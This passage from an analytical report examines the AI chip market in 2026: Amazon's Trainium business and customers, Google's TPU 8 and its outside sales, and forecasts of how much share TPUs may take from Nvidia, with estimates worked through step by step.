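| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 4,900 | 24,500 |
| Time to read 100 GB of weights (milliseconds) | 20.4 | 4.1 |

Trainium4 would have twice the peak arithmetic speed of a TPU 8t and almost three times the memory bandwidth of a TPU 8i. It would also have more memory bandwidth than a Rubin GPU, but a lower peak arithmetic speed.

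The tenfold figure probably applies only to FP4. Converge Digest reported that when Amazon first described Trainium4 in December 2025, it was targeting at least six times Trainium3's speed at FP4 but only three times at FP8. The simplest explanation is that Trainium3 runs both formats at the same speed, while Trainium4 runs FP4 twice as fast as FP8. If that ratio still holds, developers who stay with FP8 will see a speedup of about five times.

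Amazon is also adding a way to compress the key-value cache, which would leave room to serve more users at once. In Amazon's internal tests, it shrank the cache by a factor of about 3.5 with no loss of quality, 金融界 reports.

Trainium4 will face tougher competition than Trainium3 did. Rubin is already shipping, and TPU 8 may be generally available several months before Trainium4.

### A $25 billion chip business

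In July 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company's chip business had passed a run rate of $25 billion and was growing by more than 100% a year (Chen, 2026, *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*). That run rate was about 15% of AWS's revenue at the time.

The $25 billion isn't all from AI accelerators. 金融界 says it covers three product lines:

- Trainium
- Graviton, a general-purpose processor that competes with those from Intel and AMD
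- Nitro, which handles networking and security in AWS's servers

Amazon has not published a breakdown of its chip revenue. Estimating one is especially hard because of Nitro, which is used in every server that AWS rents out through its main computing service. Customers don't rent Nitro separately, so Amazon presumably counts part of each server's rental price as Nitro revenue.

Anthropic's use of Trainium gives a rough idea of the chip's share of the $25 billion. Claude runs on more than a million Trainium2 chips. If Amazon earned $1 an hour from each of a million chips, they would bring in $8.8 billion a year, or about a third of the total. At $1.50 an hour, the figure would be $13.1 billion, more than half. These hourly rates are guesses, but they suggest that Trainium contributes a large part of the total, but not all of it.

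By July, customers had also committed to spend $225 billion. This is probably mostly for Trainium, since AI developers sign the largest contracts, but it isn't clear whether Graviton is included. Jassy said in October that commitments for both had grown more than 20-fold in a year. Graviton's share may be substantial, because AI agents do much of their work on ordinary processors like Graviton. Meta uses tens of millions of Graviton cores for its Muse agent.

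Jassy has also said that Amazon's chip business would have brought in about $50 billion a year if it had sold its chips outright, including to AWS. TechSpot calculates that this could reach $100 billion by the time outside sales begin. Both figures are hypothetical, and most of the sales would be from one part of Amazon to another.

### Who uses Trainium

Anthropic is by far the most important of the users whose chips Amazon has counted. Chen and Patel report that it uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 to serve Claude to customers and to generate trial answers for reinforcement learning. Under its contract with AWS, Anthropic owes at least $110 billion by 2036. The contract covers cloud services in general, but if Amazon includes all of it in the $225 billion, Anthropic accounts for almost half of that total.

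OpenAI will reduce this dependence. It has committed to use two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, starting in 2027.

Other customers are much smaller:

- **Runway** trained a model for controlling robots on Trainium3. It worked with Annapurna to cut the robot's wait for its next action to 104 milliseconds.
- **Odyssey** builds models that simulate environments. It reached more than 85% of Trainium3's peak arithmetic speed on some demanding tasks.
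- **Ricoh, Karakuri and several other companies** have cut their training and inference costs by up to 50%, according to AWS.

Amazon also points to Bedrock, its service for using many companies' models through one interface. Trainium handles most of Bedrock's traffic, and nearly 80% of the *Fortune* 100 use Trainium through Bedrock. These companies didn't have to choose the chip or move software to it, because Amazon decides where to run the models they request.

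Trainium probably depends on Anthropic more than Bedrock's number of customers suggests, because Claude is one of the service's main attractions. If developers turned away from Claude, Amazon would lose revenue from both Anthropic and Bedrock. It could still use the chips for other models. Bedrock now also offers models from OpenAI and SpaceX, and the Chinese models Kimi and GLM.

### Selling Trainium outside AWS

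In July, Jassy said there was a "real chance" that Amazon would sell Trainium to data centres it doesn't run. On the October earnings call, Amazon said it planned to begin these sales by the end of 2027. Jassy said customers had kept asking for them because demand for Trainium was so strong.

Amazon will start with complete systems, as Google did. TechSpot reports that Annapurna's engineers are testing Trainium in buildings that AWS didn't design and with other companies' networking equipment. Amazon has also brought back Mike Clayville, who helped build AWS's business with large companies, to plan the sales strategy. The first systems will use Trainium3, according to Xie and colleagues.

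Amazon made these sales easier in December 2025 by moving Annapurna out of AWS and into a group under Peter DeSantis, who reports directly to Jassy. The chip unit now has its own profit and loss, so it can gain from selling to a company that AWS regards as a competitor.

DeSantis told Bloomberg that the hardest part would be getting enough supply from TSMC. *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call* (Chen, 2026) also links the decision to TSMC's capacity.

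AWS has no spare accelerators to sell. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that it installs one about every 14 seconds and that customers take up the capacity almost as fast. Short-term capacity on older Trainium chips now costs more than it did in the first half of the year. Waiting until late 2027 gives Amazon time to reserve more production, but if TSMC can't supply enough, Amazon will have to choose between its own cloud and outside buyers, as Google does.

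Trainium4 may be easier to install in data centres that already have Nvidia's racks. Amazon says it is designing the chip to work with NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies' chips use Nvidia's links, and to fit a rack design that Nvidia's GPUs also use. This would leave Amazon partly dependent on Nvidia's technology, a dependence Google avoids by using its own links and switches.

### Amazon against Google

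| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Newest generally available chip | Trainium3 | Ironwood |
| Chips on the same fast links | 144 | 9,216 |
| New hardware for decode | Trainium3SR, with a separate SRAM chip | TPU 8i, with SRAM and HBM in one package |
| PyTorch software | TorchNeuron | TorchTPU |
| First systems delivered to outside buyers | Planned for late 2027 | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic's average yearly minimum, compared with cloud revenue | 6% | 13% |
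| Own language model | Ergo | Gemini |

Google has stronger hardware than Amazon for the largest training runs because its pods are much bigger. The two companies are closer in inference, where SemiAnalysis's November tests showed Trainium3 and Google's TPU both competing with Nvidia's GB300 on cost. If Trainium4 meets its targets, it will be much faster than either version of TPU 8, though Google may have a ninth generation on the way by then.

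**Software.** Trainium's older PyTorch software, like Google's for TPUs, made developers add special commands and work around a compiler. Both companies have since developed software that runs ordinary PyTorch code. Amazon's version, TorchNeuron, supports eager mode and became open source in October. SemiAnalysis' engineers used it on Trainium3 for several weeks and liked it, but they ran into bugs and judged it "nowhere close" to CUDA's maturity.

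Experts such as those at Anthropic can instead control the chip directly, scheduling each operation and deciding what to keep in memory. Ron Diamant, Trainium's chief architect, expects them to spend a lot of effort on the last 5% of performance. But Reactor, a smaller AI infrastructure start-up, needed a couple of months, several Amazon employees and a large group of AI agents to get one model running. It still does most of its work on Nvidia's chips.

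Google's advantage is that it has trained Gemini on TPUs for years, so its compiler and its tools for very large training runs have had far more use than Amazon's. Amazon is trying to catch up partly through a $7.5 billion deal for most of the staff and technology of Decart, which makes software for moving AI models between chips.

Google is about a year and a half ahead of Amazon in outside sales. It has already delivered systems, signed up Oracle and helped set up Crux AI, while Amazon is still testing its chips in unfamiliar buildings. But Amazon may find its smaller systems easier to sell. A customer who wants to try Trainium can buy one UltraServer, which is closer in size to the Nvidia racks it already knows.

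Google's cloud business depends more on Anthropic than Amazon's does, because Anthropic has promised Google more money per year and AWS is the larger business, with a run rate of $184 billion according to Amazon (2026).

Amazon's chip programme depends more on Anthropic than Google's does. If Anthropic left, Google would still need huge numbers of TPUs for Gemini, Search and YouTube. Amazon has shopping, Alexa and its own models, but none of these is known to use close to a million Trainium chips. Until OpenAI's two gigawatts of Trainium capacity come online, Trainium relies heavily on Anthropic, which also buys from Google, Nvidia and AMD.

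Google's biggest advantage over Amazon is having its own leading model. Gemini is among the best in the world, and its developers work alongside the TPU's designers. The most advanced model known to run on Trainium at scale is Claude, which belongs to another company, Anthropic.

Ergo gives Amazon a large model of its own to design chips for. Xie and colleagues describe Ergo's structure as very conservative, with no ideas newer than DeepSeek's R1 of January 2025, though they approve of Amazon's decision to concentrate on the model's training data. The Information's *Amazon Chases Google’s TPU Momentum With a Fast Inference Chip* still calls AWS "a laggard" in both AI chips and models. DeSantis now runs both efforts and hopes closer cooperation will improve them. For now, Amazon has to learn from Anthropic much of what a leading model needs.

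Amazon's data centres may cost it less than Google's. Jassy says AWS owns most of its capacity or leases it for long periods, and that a cloud company's operating margin is about 35 percentage points lower when it rents from neoclouds. The figure is a competitor's estimate, but Google's growing use of rented capacity does reduce its cloud margin.

### Why both still offer Nvidia's GPUs

Neither Amazon nor Google is close to giving up Nvidia. AWS CEO Matt Garman said in December that AWS had the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and would add two million more over two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). Google Cloud is also offering Nvidia's Rubin.

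AWS currently installs one accelerator every 14 seconds, or about 2.25 million a year. At a million a year, those two million Nvidia GPUs would be a little under half of that total, and Trainium would presumably make up most of the rest. The pace will probably rise, since Amazon expects to spend $220 billion in 2026 and plans to spend significantly more in 2027. This rough comparison suggests that AWS needs both kinds of chip.

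Much of the demand comes from customers who already have software for Nvidia's chips. Garman says the demand extends across almost every type of customer. A cloud company that offered only its own accelerators would lose many customers to Microsoft, Oracle or a neocloud, along with their spending on storage, databases and ordinary processors. Amazon may earn less from renting out a GPU than a Trainium, but it earns more than it would if the customer left.

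Nvidia has reserved its own production capacity at TSMC and its own HBM, so buying its GPUs lets Amazon and Google install more computing power than their own chip orders would allow. It also protects them if one of their own new chips is late or runs a popular model badly. Large customers such as Anthropic and OpenAI want the same protection, and they can get it from a single cloud company if it offers Nvidia's chips alongside its own.

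## What TPU 8 means for Nvidia's market share

Google's share of the chips that it and Nvidia supply in 2026 is about 28% counting every TPU, but less than 4% counting only the systems that Google sells to outside customers. Google keeps most TPUs for its own services or rents them out through its cloud, so they don't appear as chip sales.

### Counting chips, capacity or money

The measures can differ widely even for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates how many chips of each type the main designers supplied in each quarter. Adding up its figures for the third quarter of 2024 gives three different shares for Google:

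| Third quarter of 2024 | Nvidia | Google | Google's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,066,000 | 559,000 | 34% |
| Capacity (H100 equivalents) | 832,000 | 183,000 | 18% |
| Spending | $23.1 billion | $2.1 billion | 8% |

Google's share of capacity was much lower than its share of chips because most of its chips in that quarter were the small TPU v5e, which has about a fifth of the peak 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100.

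The spending figures are not directly comparable. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts Nvidia's chips at the price customers pay, and Google's at the price Google pays Broadcom and other suppliers. Nvidia's price includes a gross margin of about 75%. If Nvidia's chips were counted at its own cost, the $23.1 billion would fall to about $5.8 billion, and Google's share would rise to 27%.

Capacity is the best of these measures for comparing how much computing each company supplies. Revenue is better for judging how much business Nvidia has lost, because Nvidia earns nothing from a TPU, no matter where the chip runs.

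### Nvidia's share in 2026

Nvidia supplied almost two thirds of new capacity in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*.

| Fourth quarter of 2025 | H100 equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

Epoch AI says these estimates could typically be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. An error of that size in Google's figure alone would put its share as low as 16% or as high as 29%.

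Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the quarter before. Their combined computing capacity grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100 equivalents, because more of them were powerful models. TPU 8 may account for part of this growth, as CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of the TPU 8i during its third quarter.

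Nvidia's results allow a rough estimate of its own capacity for a similar period:

1. Nvidia had data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion from August to October 2026.
2. Networking equipment usually brings in 15–20% of this revenue, according to Epoch AI, which leaves about $89 billion for chips and servers.
3. Epoch AI's price range for a GB300 is $38,000–49,000 per GPU. At the midpoint, $89 billion buys about 2 million GPUs.
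4. Each GB300 has about 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed, so the total is about 5.1 million H100 equivalents.

The best available figure for Google's TPU revenue is a forecast of about $12 billion for 2026, reported by 李. Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year will be well over $300 billion.

| 2026 | Nvidia | Google | Google's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, third quarter | About 2 million | About 800,000 | 28% |
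| Capacity, third quarter (H100 equivalents) | About 5.1 million | About 2 million | 28% |
| Sales to outside customers, whole year | Over $300 billion | About $12 billion | Under 4% |

Google's share of chips was lower than in 2024, but its share of capacity was 10 percentage points higher because its chips were much faster. The average TPU that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 matched a GB300 at 8-bit arithmetic.

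The more recent trend is less certain. By the same calculation, Google's share of the two companies' capacity rose from 25% at the end of 2025 to 28%, a change well within the margin of error. If AMD, Amazon and Huawei kept their combined 13% of the market, Nvidia still supplied about 63% of all new capacity.

Broadcom's revenue is another way to follow the trend. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Broadcom Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Broadcom earned $16.7 billion from AI chips in the quarter to early August and forecast $21.7 billion for the next one, which roughly matches Nvidia's August–October quarter. Each company also gave its growth from a year earlier, so the comparison can go back a year:

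| | Late 2025 | Late 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue | $51.2 billion | $107.6 billion | $56.4 billion |
| Broadcom's AI chip revenue | $6.5 billion | $21.7 billion (forecast) | $15.2 billion |
| Broadcom's share of the two | 11% | 17% | |

Broadcom's figures overstate its TPU revenue because they include networking chips and accelerators for other customers, such as OpenAI. They still show custom chip revenue growing about twice as fast as Nvidia's in percentage terms, though Nvidia added almost four times as much revenue in dollars.

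### What analysts said in April

When Google announced TPU 8, analysts mostly discussed its design and said little about market share. Bajarin (2026), in *Google’s TPU Strategy Offers a Clearer View of the Next AI Bottleneck*, declined to rank the chips against their competitors and called such a ranking less useful at that stage. That was sensible, since no outsider had tested the chips.

TechInsights' *Google Cloud Next ’26* (2026) argued that competition was moving from individual chips to complete systems. This shift helps Google, whose chips are individually slower than Nvidia's. But Nvidia also sells complete systems, with its own processors, links and networking in its racks.

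Larry Carvalho of the consultancy RobustCloud told TechTarget that the way the TPU 8i handles memory could set Google apart, because memory was in short supply. But the 8i does less arithmetic than a Rubin GPU for each gigabyte of HBM, so a memory shortage limits Google at least as much as Nvidia.

Carvalho also said TPUs were "mostly for Google use, with some usage by Anthropic". That was a fair description in April, although Anthropic had already ordered several gigawatts of capacity. By December, Meta had TPUs in its own data centres, Oracle had agreed to offer them, and OpenAI reportedly planned to buy some.

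Chirag Dekate of Gartner said that most companies will use AI chips through a cloud provider instead of running their own, so the provider often decides which chip to use. Amazon already does this with Bedrock, where most of the traffic runs on Trainium. A company can therefore move from Nvidia's chips to TPUs simply by paying for Gemini.

### Forecasts of TPU sales

Forecasts of TPU sales have risen sharply. According to Fortune (2025), Morgan Stanley estimated in December 2025 that every 500,000 TPUs sold to outside data centres could add about $13 billion to Alphabet's 2027 revenue, which works out to about $26,000 per TPU. In August 2026, Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak forecast TPU sales of $84 billion for 2027, more than six times that $13 billion.

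| Forecaster | Published | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | August 2026 | – | $84 billion | $108 billion |
| Evercore ISI | October 2026 | – | $75 billion | $113 billion |
| An analyst cited by Parekh | October 2026 | – | – | $138 billion |
| Probably Bloomberg Intelligence | November 2026 | $12 billion | – | Over $135 billion |

The Evercore figures come from EconoTimes' *Evercore Sees Google TPU Sales Reaching $113 Billion in 2028* (2026), and the $138 billion figure comes from Parekh's *Google’s TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic* (2026). 李 attributes the November forecast to an industry research firm, probably Bloomberg Intelligence, because the same article quotes Mandeep Singh, who works there, on TPU prices.

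The Morgan Stanley and November forecasts both exclude what customers pay to use TPUs in Google's cloud. The November forecast includes related hardware and software as well as the chips.

Nowak's forecast is the easiest to check because it gives how much power the systems will use. IEEE ComSoc reports that Nowak expects Google to sell 3.2 gigawatts of TPU systems in 2027 and 4.2 gigawatts in 2028. The forecast works out to about $26 billion per gigawatt in both years. At Morgan Stanley's earlier price of $26,000 per TPU, that implies about one kilowatt per TPU, close to the figure for Anthropic's first million chips.

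The assumed price may be too low. CRN reports that Broadcom closed $35 billion of financing for a one-gigawatt Anthropic deployment. If all of that pays for TPU systems, Nowak's 4.2 gigawatts would be worth $147 billion at the same price per gigawatt, more than any forecast in the table. Different price assumptions could therefore explain most of the gap between $108 billion and $138 billion, even if the analysts expect Google to sell similar numbers of chips.

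All of these forecasts require very rapid growth. Going from $12 billion to $135 billion in two years is a more than elevenfold increase. At $26,000 each, $12 billion buys about 460,000 TPUs, a little over half of what Broadcom shipped in one quarter of 2026. Google can achieve some of the growth by selling a larger share of the TPUs it makes, so it doesn't have to increase production elevenfold.

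### Fubon's forecast of 15 million TPUs

The largest forecast is in chips rather than dollars. TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026) describes a July research note in which Fubon, a Taiwanese financial group, expects Google to deploy 12–15 million ninth-generation TPUs in 2028. Fubon also expects Nvidia's shipments of data-centre GPUs to rise from 8.2 million in 2026 to 12.4 million in 2028. Google would then account for 49–55% of the two companies' combined chips.

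Fubon's figure for Nvidia in 2026 averages 2.05 million a quarter, close to the 2 million estimated from Nvidia's revenue. Its TPU figure is much higher than earlier ones. Peddie, in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling*, cites forecasts of about 4 million TPUs in 2026, 5 million in 2027 and 7 million in 2028. Duprey (2026), in *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027*, reports that by August 2026 a newer forecast for 2027 had reached 8.8 million.

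Production in the third quarter of 2026 ran at a rate of 3.2 million TPUs a year. To average 12 million in 2028, Google would have to raise output by around 20% every quarter for almost two years. Broadcom's shipments rose by 65% in one recent quarter, but that rate is hard to sustain when memory and packaging are scarce.

The ninth-generation TPU will also be harder to make, because each one combines four compute dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Fubon doubts that TSMC can meet Google's needs alone. TechSpot cites reports that Google has tested Intel's packaging and ordered millions of TPUs from Intel, but labels the whole story a rumour. A package designed for Intel's process doesn't work with TSMC's, so Google couldn't easily move those orders back if Intel ran into trouble.

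If Fubon is right about production, the sales forecasts look achievable. At $26,000 each, Google would have to sell 5.2 million TPUs to bring in $135 billion. That is 35–43% of Fubon's total, and Google could keep the rest for Gemini and its cloud. But if it made only the 7 million in Peddie's figures, it would have to sell about three quarters of them. Ninth-generation chips will probably cost more than $26,000, in which case Google could reach the same revenue by selling fewer.

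A 50% share of chips could be more or less than half of computing capacity, depending on how the ninth-generation TPU compares with Nvidia's chips in 2028. Nobody has published that comparison. These forecasts are also of little use for judging TPU 8, whose main effect on Nvidia will come in 2027.

### $135 billion beside Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion in the August–October quarter was up 110% from a year earlier. Over a full year, that rate comes to about $430 billion. TPU sales of $135 billion would then make up 24% of the two companies' combined revenue:

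135 ÷ (135 + 430) = 24%

This compares a forecast for 2028 with Nvidia's revenue in 2026, so it is right only if Nvidia stops growing. Nvidia expects to keep growing. Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, reports that the company forecast total revenue of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027 and raised its growth forecast for the year after that from 70% to 75%.

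Nvidia's revenue for the last three quarters of its current financial year adds up to $342 billion, including the forecast for January. If it grew 75% from that amount, Nvidia would bring in almost $600 billion the following year, and the actual total would be higher because the $342 billion excludes the first quarter. Data centres provide about 93% of Nvidia's revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), so they would account for at least $557 billion.

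| Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2028 | TPU share of the two, at $135 billion |
|---|---|
| $215 billion (half the current rate) | 39% |
| $430 billion (the current rate) | 24% |
| $557 billion (the minimum implied by Nvidia's forecast, then no growth) | 20% |
| $860 billion (twice the current rate) | 14% |

For 2027, Morgan Stanley's $84 billion would give Google at most 13%.

TPU revenue understates how much business Nvidia could lose, because TPUs cost less per gigawatt. At $26 billion per gigawatt, $135 billion would buy 5.2 gigawatts of TPU systems. Jensen Huang's figure for Vera Rubin is up to $40 billion per gigawatt, so Nvidia could lose up to $208 billion in sales if every customer would otherwise have bought the same capacity from it. The loss would be smaller if some customers wanted TPUs only because they couldn't get enough GPUs.

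Morgan Stanley assumes a 30% gross margin on TPU systems, which would give Google $40 billion of gross profit on $135 billion of sales. At its current margin, Nvidia would make about $322 billion of gross profit on $430 billion of sales. Google would have 24% of these combined sales but only 11% of the combined gross profit.

### Why Nvidia's shares fell in November

Nvidia's shares fell for about a week before it published its results on 17 November 2026. Several unrelated problems occurred during that period, so the fall is poor evidence of what investors thought about TPUs.

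The most obvious cause of the fall in Nvidia's share price was the resignation of Huang, its co-founder and chief executive. Xinhua confirms that he stepped down and that Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, temporarily replaced him. Wheatley links the resignation to a scandal over Huang's private life, and the fall in the share price to the resignation. Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, said the board did not intend to bring Huang back.

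Investors were also worried about AI spending overall. 李 reports that fears of a slowdown had already hurt technology shares, and that the US midterm elections had raised new doubts about data-centre projects. Singh thinks local opposition could cut technology companies' planned 2027 spending of $1.4 trillion by 5–7%, or $70–98 billion, which is about as much as analysts expect Google to earn from TPU sales that year. Such a cut would hurt Google's chip business as well as Nvidia's.

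Competition from TPUs had already affected valuations before TPU 8. SemiAnalysis wrote at the time that investors had come to value companies in Google's supply chain more highly, at the expense of those that supply Nvidia. Nvidia responded that it was well ahead of the competition.

TPUs may have contributed in November too. News of OpenAI's plans and the Oracle deal came out in late October, and Google announced two more versions of TPU 8 on 9 November. But Nvidia's shares rose more than 4% in late trading after its results beat analysts' revenue forecasts by almost $7 billion. Nothing about Google's chips had changed that day, so the results seem to have reassured investors about Nvidia's own business.

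### The case that TPUs take a large share

A few companies buy most of the world's AI chips, so their purchasing decisions could shift a large part of the market. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity. Google already relies mainly on TPUs, Meta is negotiating for more TPUs, and Oracle will offer them from 2027.

Nvidia could also lose sales as AI developers turn to Broadcom. CRN reports that Broadcom is working with Apollo and Blackstone to provide more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. At Huang's price, 20 gigawatts of Vera Rubin would cost up to $800 billion. Some of Broadcom's capacity will use OpenAI's own chip rather than TPUs, but Nvidia would lose those sales too. Forecasts of Google's TPU sales could understate Nvidia's loss because they may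 leave out what Broadcom sells directly.

Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, says the TPU 8i performs as well as Vera Rubin or better, but Broadcom profits from every TPU it supplies. A Rubin GPU can read its memory 2.2 times as fast as a TPU 8i, so the specifications don't support his claim chip for chip, and TPUs would have to beat Nvidia on cost.

For TPUs to take a large share, three things have to go right:

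- **Supply.** TSMC, Intel and the memory makers have to provide several times as much capacity for TPUs by 2028. They would probably have to give Google some of the capacity that Nvidia wants.
- **Price.** Nvidia has to keep its prices high instead of using its large margin to undercut TPUs.
- **Demand.** Large customers have to buy TPUs in place of Nvidia's chips. So far they have mostly bought both.

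Google would be very unlikely to reach half the market in 2028 if TPU shipments stayed near 800,000 a quarter through 2027, or if TPU sales fell well short of Evercore's $75 billion figure. Orders from Meta and OpenAI would make that share more likely, especially if either company also planned to use fewer Nvidia systems.

### The case that Nvidia keeps its lead

Nvidia raised its growth forecast three weeks after the news about OpenAI, Oracle and Anthropic's huge TPU commitments. It knows what its customers have ordered, and it evidently doesn't expect them to cut back much in 2027. A company has reasons to sound confident after losing its chief executive, but it would soon suffer for a forecast it couldn't meet.

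Nvidia has also grown almost as fast as the market. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the total capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew 2.1-fold in the year to October 2026. If each dollar bought 20% more capacity than a year earlier, the capacity Nvidia sold also grew about 2.5-fold.

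Nvidia's newer B300 probably doesn't provide more 8-bit computing power per dollar than the B200, because it costs more and is faster mainly at FP4, a 4-bit format. Epoch AI's measure doesn't count FP4 performance. A measure based on FP4 would give Nvidia a larger share of 2026 shipments, though Google's share on that measure should recover as TPU 8 replaces Ironwood, which has no FP4 circuits.

Nvidia's market share also depends on the type of work AI chips do. Channel Insider's *Broadcom AI Chip Revenue Jumps 221% as Custom Silicon Challenges Nvidia* argues that custom chips are taking over predictable, high-volume work while GPUs handle tasks that need flexibility. Predictable work includes serving one popular model to millions of people. Research on new kinds of model is unpredictable, as is the work of thousands of smaller companies that can't afford to tune software for each chip. Nvidia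 could keep its lead if unpredictable work grows as fast as the predictable kind.

This outcome also depends on supply, price and demand:

- **Supply.** Nvidia has to get at least its current share of TSMC's capacity and of HBM. Large, reliable orders help it do so.
- **Price.** Customers have to keep accepting Nvidia's prices, or Nvidia has to limit discounts to the few that might leave.
- **Demand.** AI models have to keep changing fast enough for flexible chips to be worth the extra cost.

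Broadcom's faster growth already counts against this view. That growth could be temporary, because Anthropic placed its largest orders within a short period and Nvidia had only just begun to ship Rubin. If Broadcom still outgrows Nvidia in late 2027, with Rubin in full supply, those two reasons will no longer explain it. A steady fall in Nvidia's gross margin would be another warning sign, because it would suggest that Nvidia was cutting prices to keep customers.

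### The case that Nvidia loses share but keeps growing

Nvidia can lose a lot of its share and still sell more in a market that grows this fast. Suppose customers buy 100 units of computing capacity in one year and 250 in the next, in line with the recent trend. With 65.5% of the market, Nvidia supplies 65.5 units in the first year. If its share falls to 50% in the second year, it supplies 125 units, an increase of 91%.

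Nvidia's share would have to drop below 26% before it supplied less capacity than the year before. Its revenue would start to shrink at a higher share, because the price of capacity usually falls over time. If each unit cost 30% less in the second year, revenue would shrink once Nvidia's share fell below 37%.

In the 2026 figures, Broadcom's share of its and Nvidia's combined AI revenue rose by about six percentage points in a year, while Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled. Nvidia's forecast implies that it will add more than $250 billion of revenue in the year to January 2028, around three times the forecasts for TPU sales in 2027.

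Fubon's forecast is also compatible with this outcome, because it has Nvidia's shipments rising by about half between 2026 and 2028 even as Google's catch up. Shilov therefore says Google's expansion is not necessarily a problem for Nvidia, and TechSpot points out that Google could meet its target and still buy Nvidia's chips.

Google and Nvidia both need more memory and factory capacity each year, but neither has to take it from the other. A shortage helps Nvidia's revenue in the short run, since customers who can't get enough chips have little choice but to pay its prices. Nvidia's revenue can still grow if those prices fall gradually, as long as volumes rise faster.

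Nvidia's share is most vulnerable to a slowdown in demand. If spending on AI stopped growing, every TPU order would be more likely to replace an Nvidia order. Anthropic's contracts could make this worse for Nvidia, because Anthropic can leave its agreements for SpaceX's Nvidia GPUs much more easily than its contract with Google. If Anthropic struggled and gave up those GPUs, SpaceX could rent them to other customers, some of whose demand might otherwise have led to new Nvidia orders.

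Results over the next year should show more clearly whether Google is gaining on Nvidia. If Google's share of the two companies' new capacity is still near 28% in late 2027, Nvidia will have largely kept its lead. If Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls while TPU shipments keep rising, Google will be taking existing business from Nvidia. There was no visible sign of this by December 2026.
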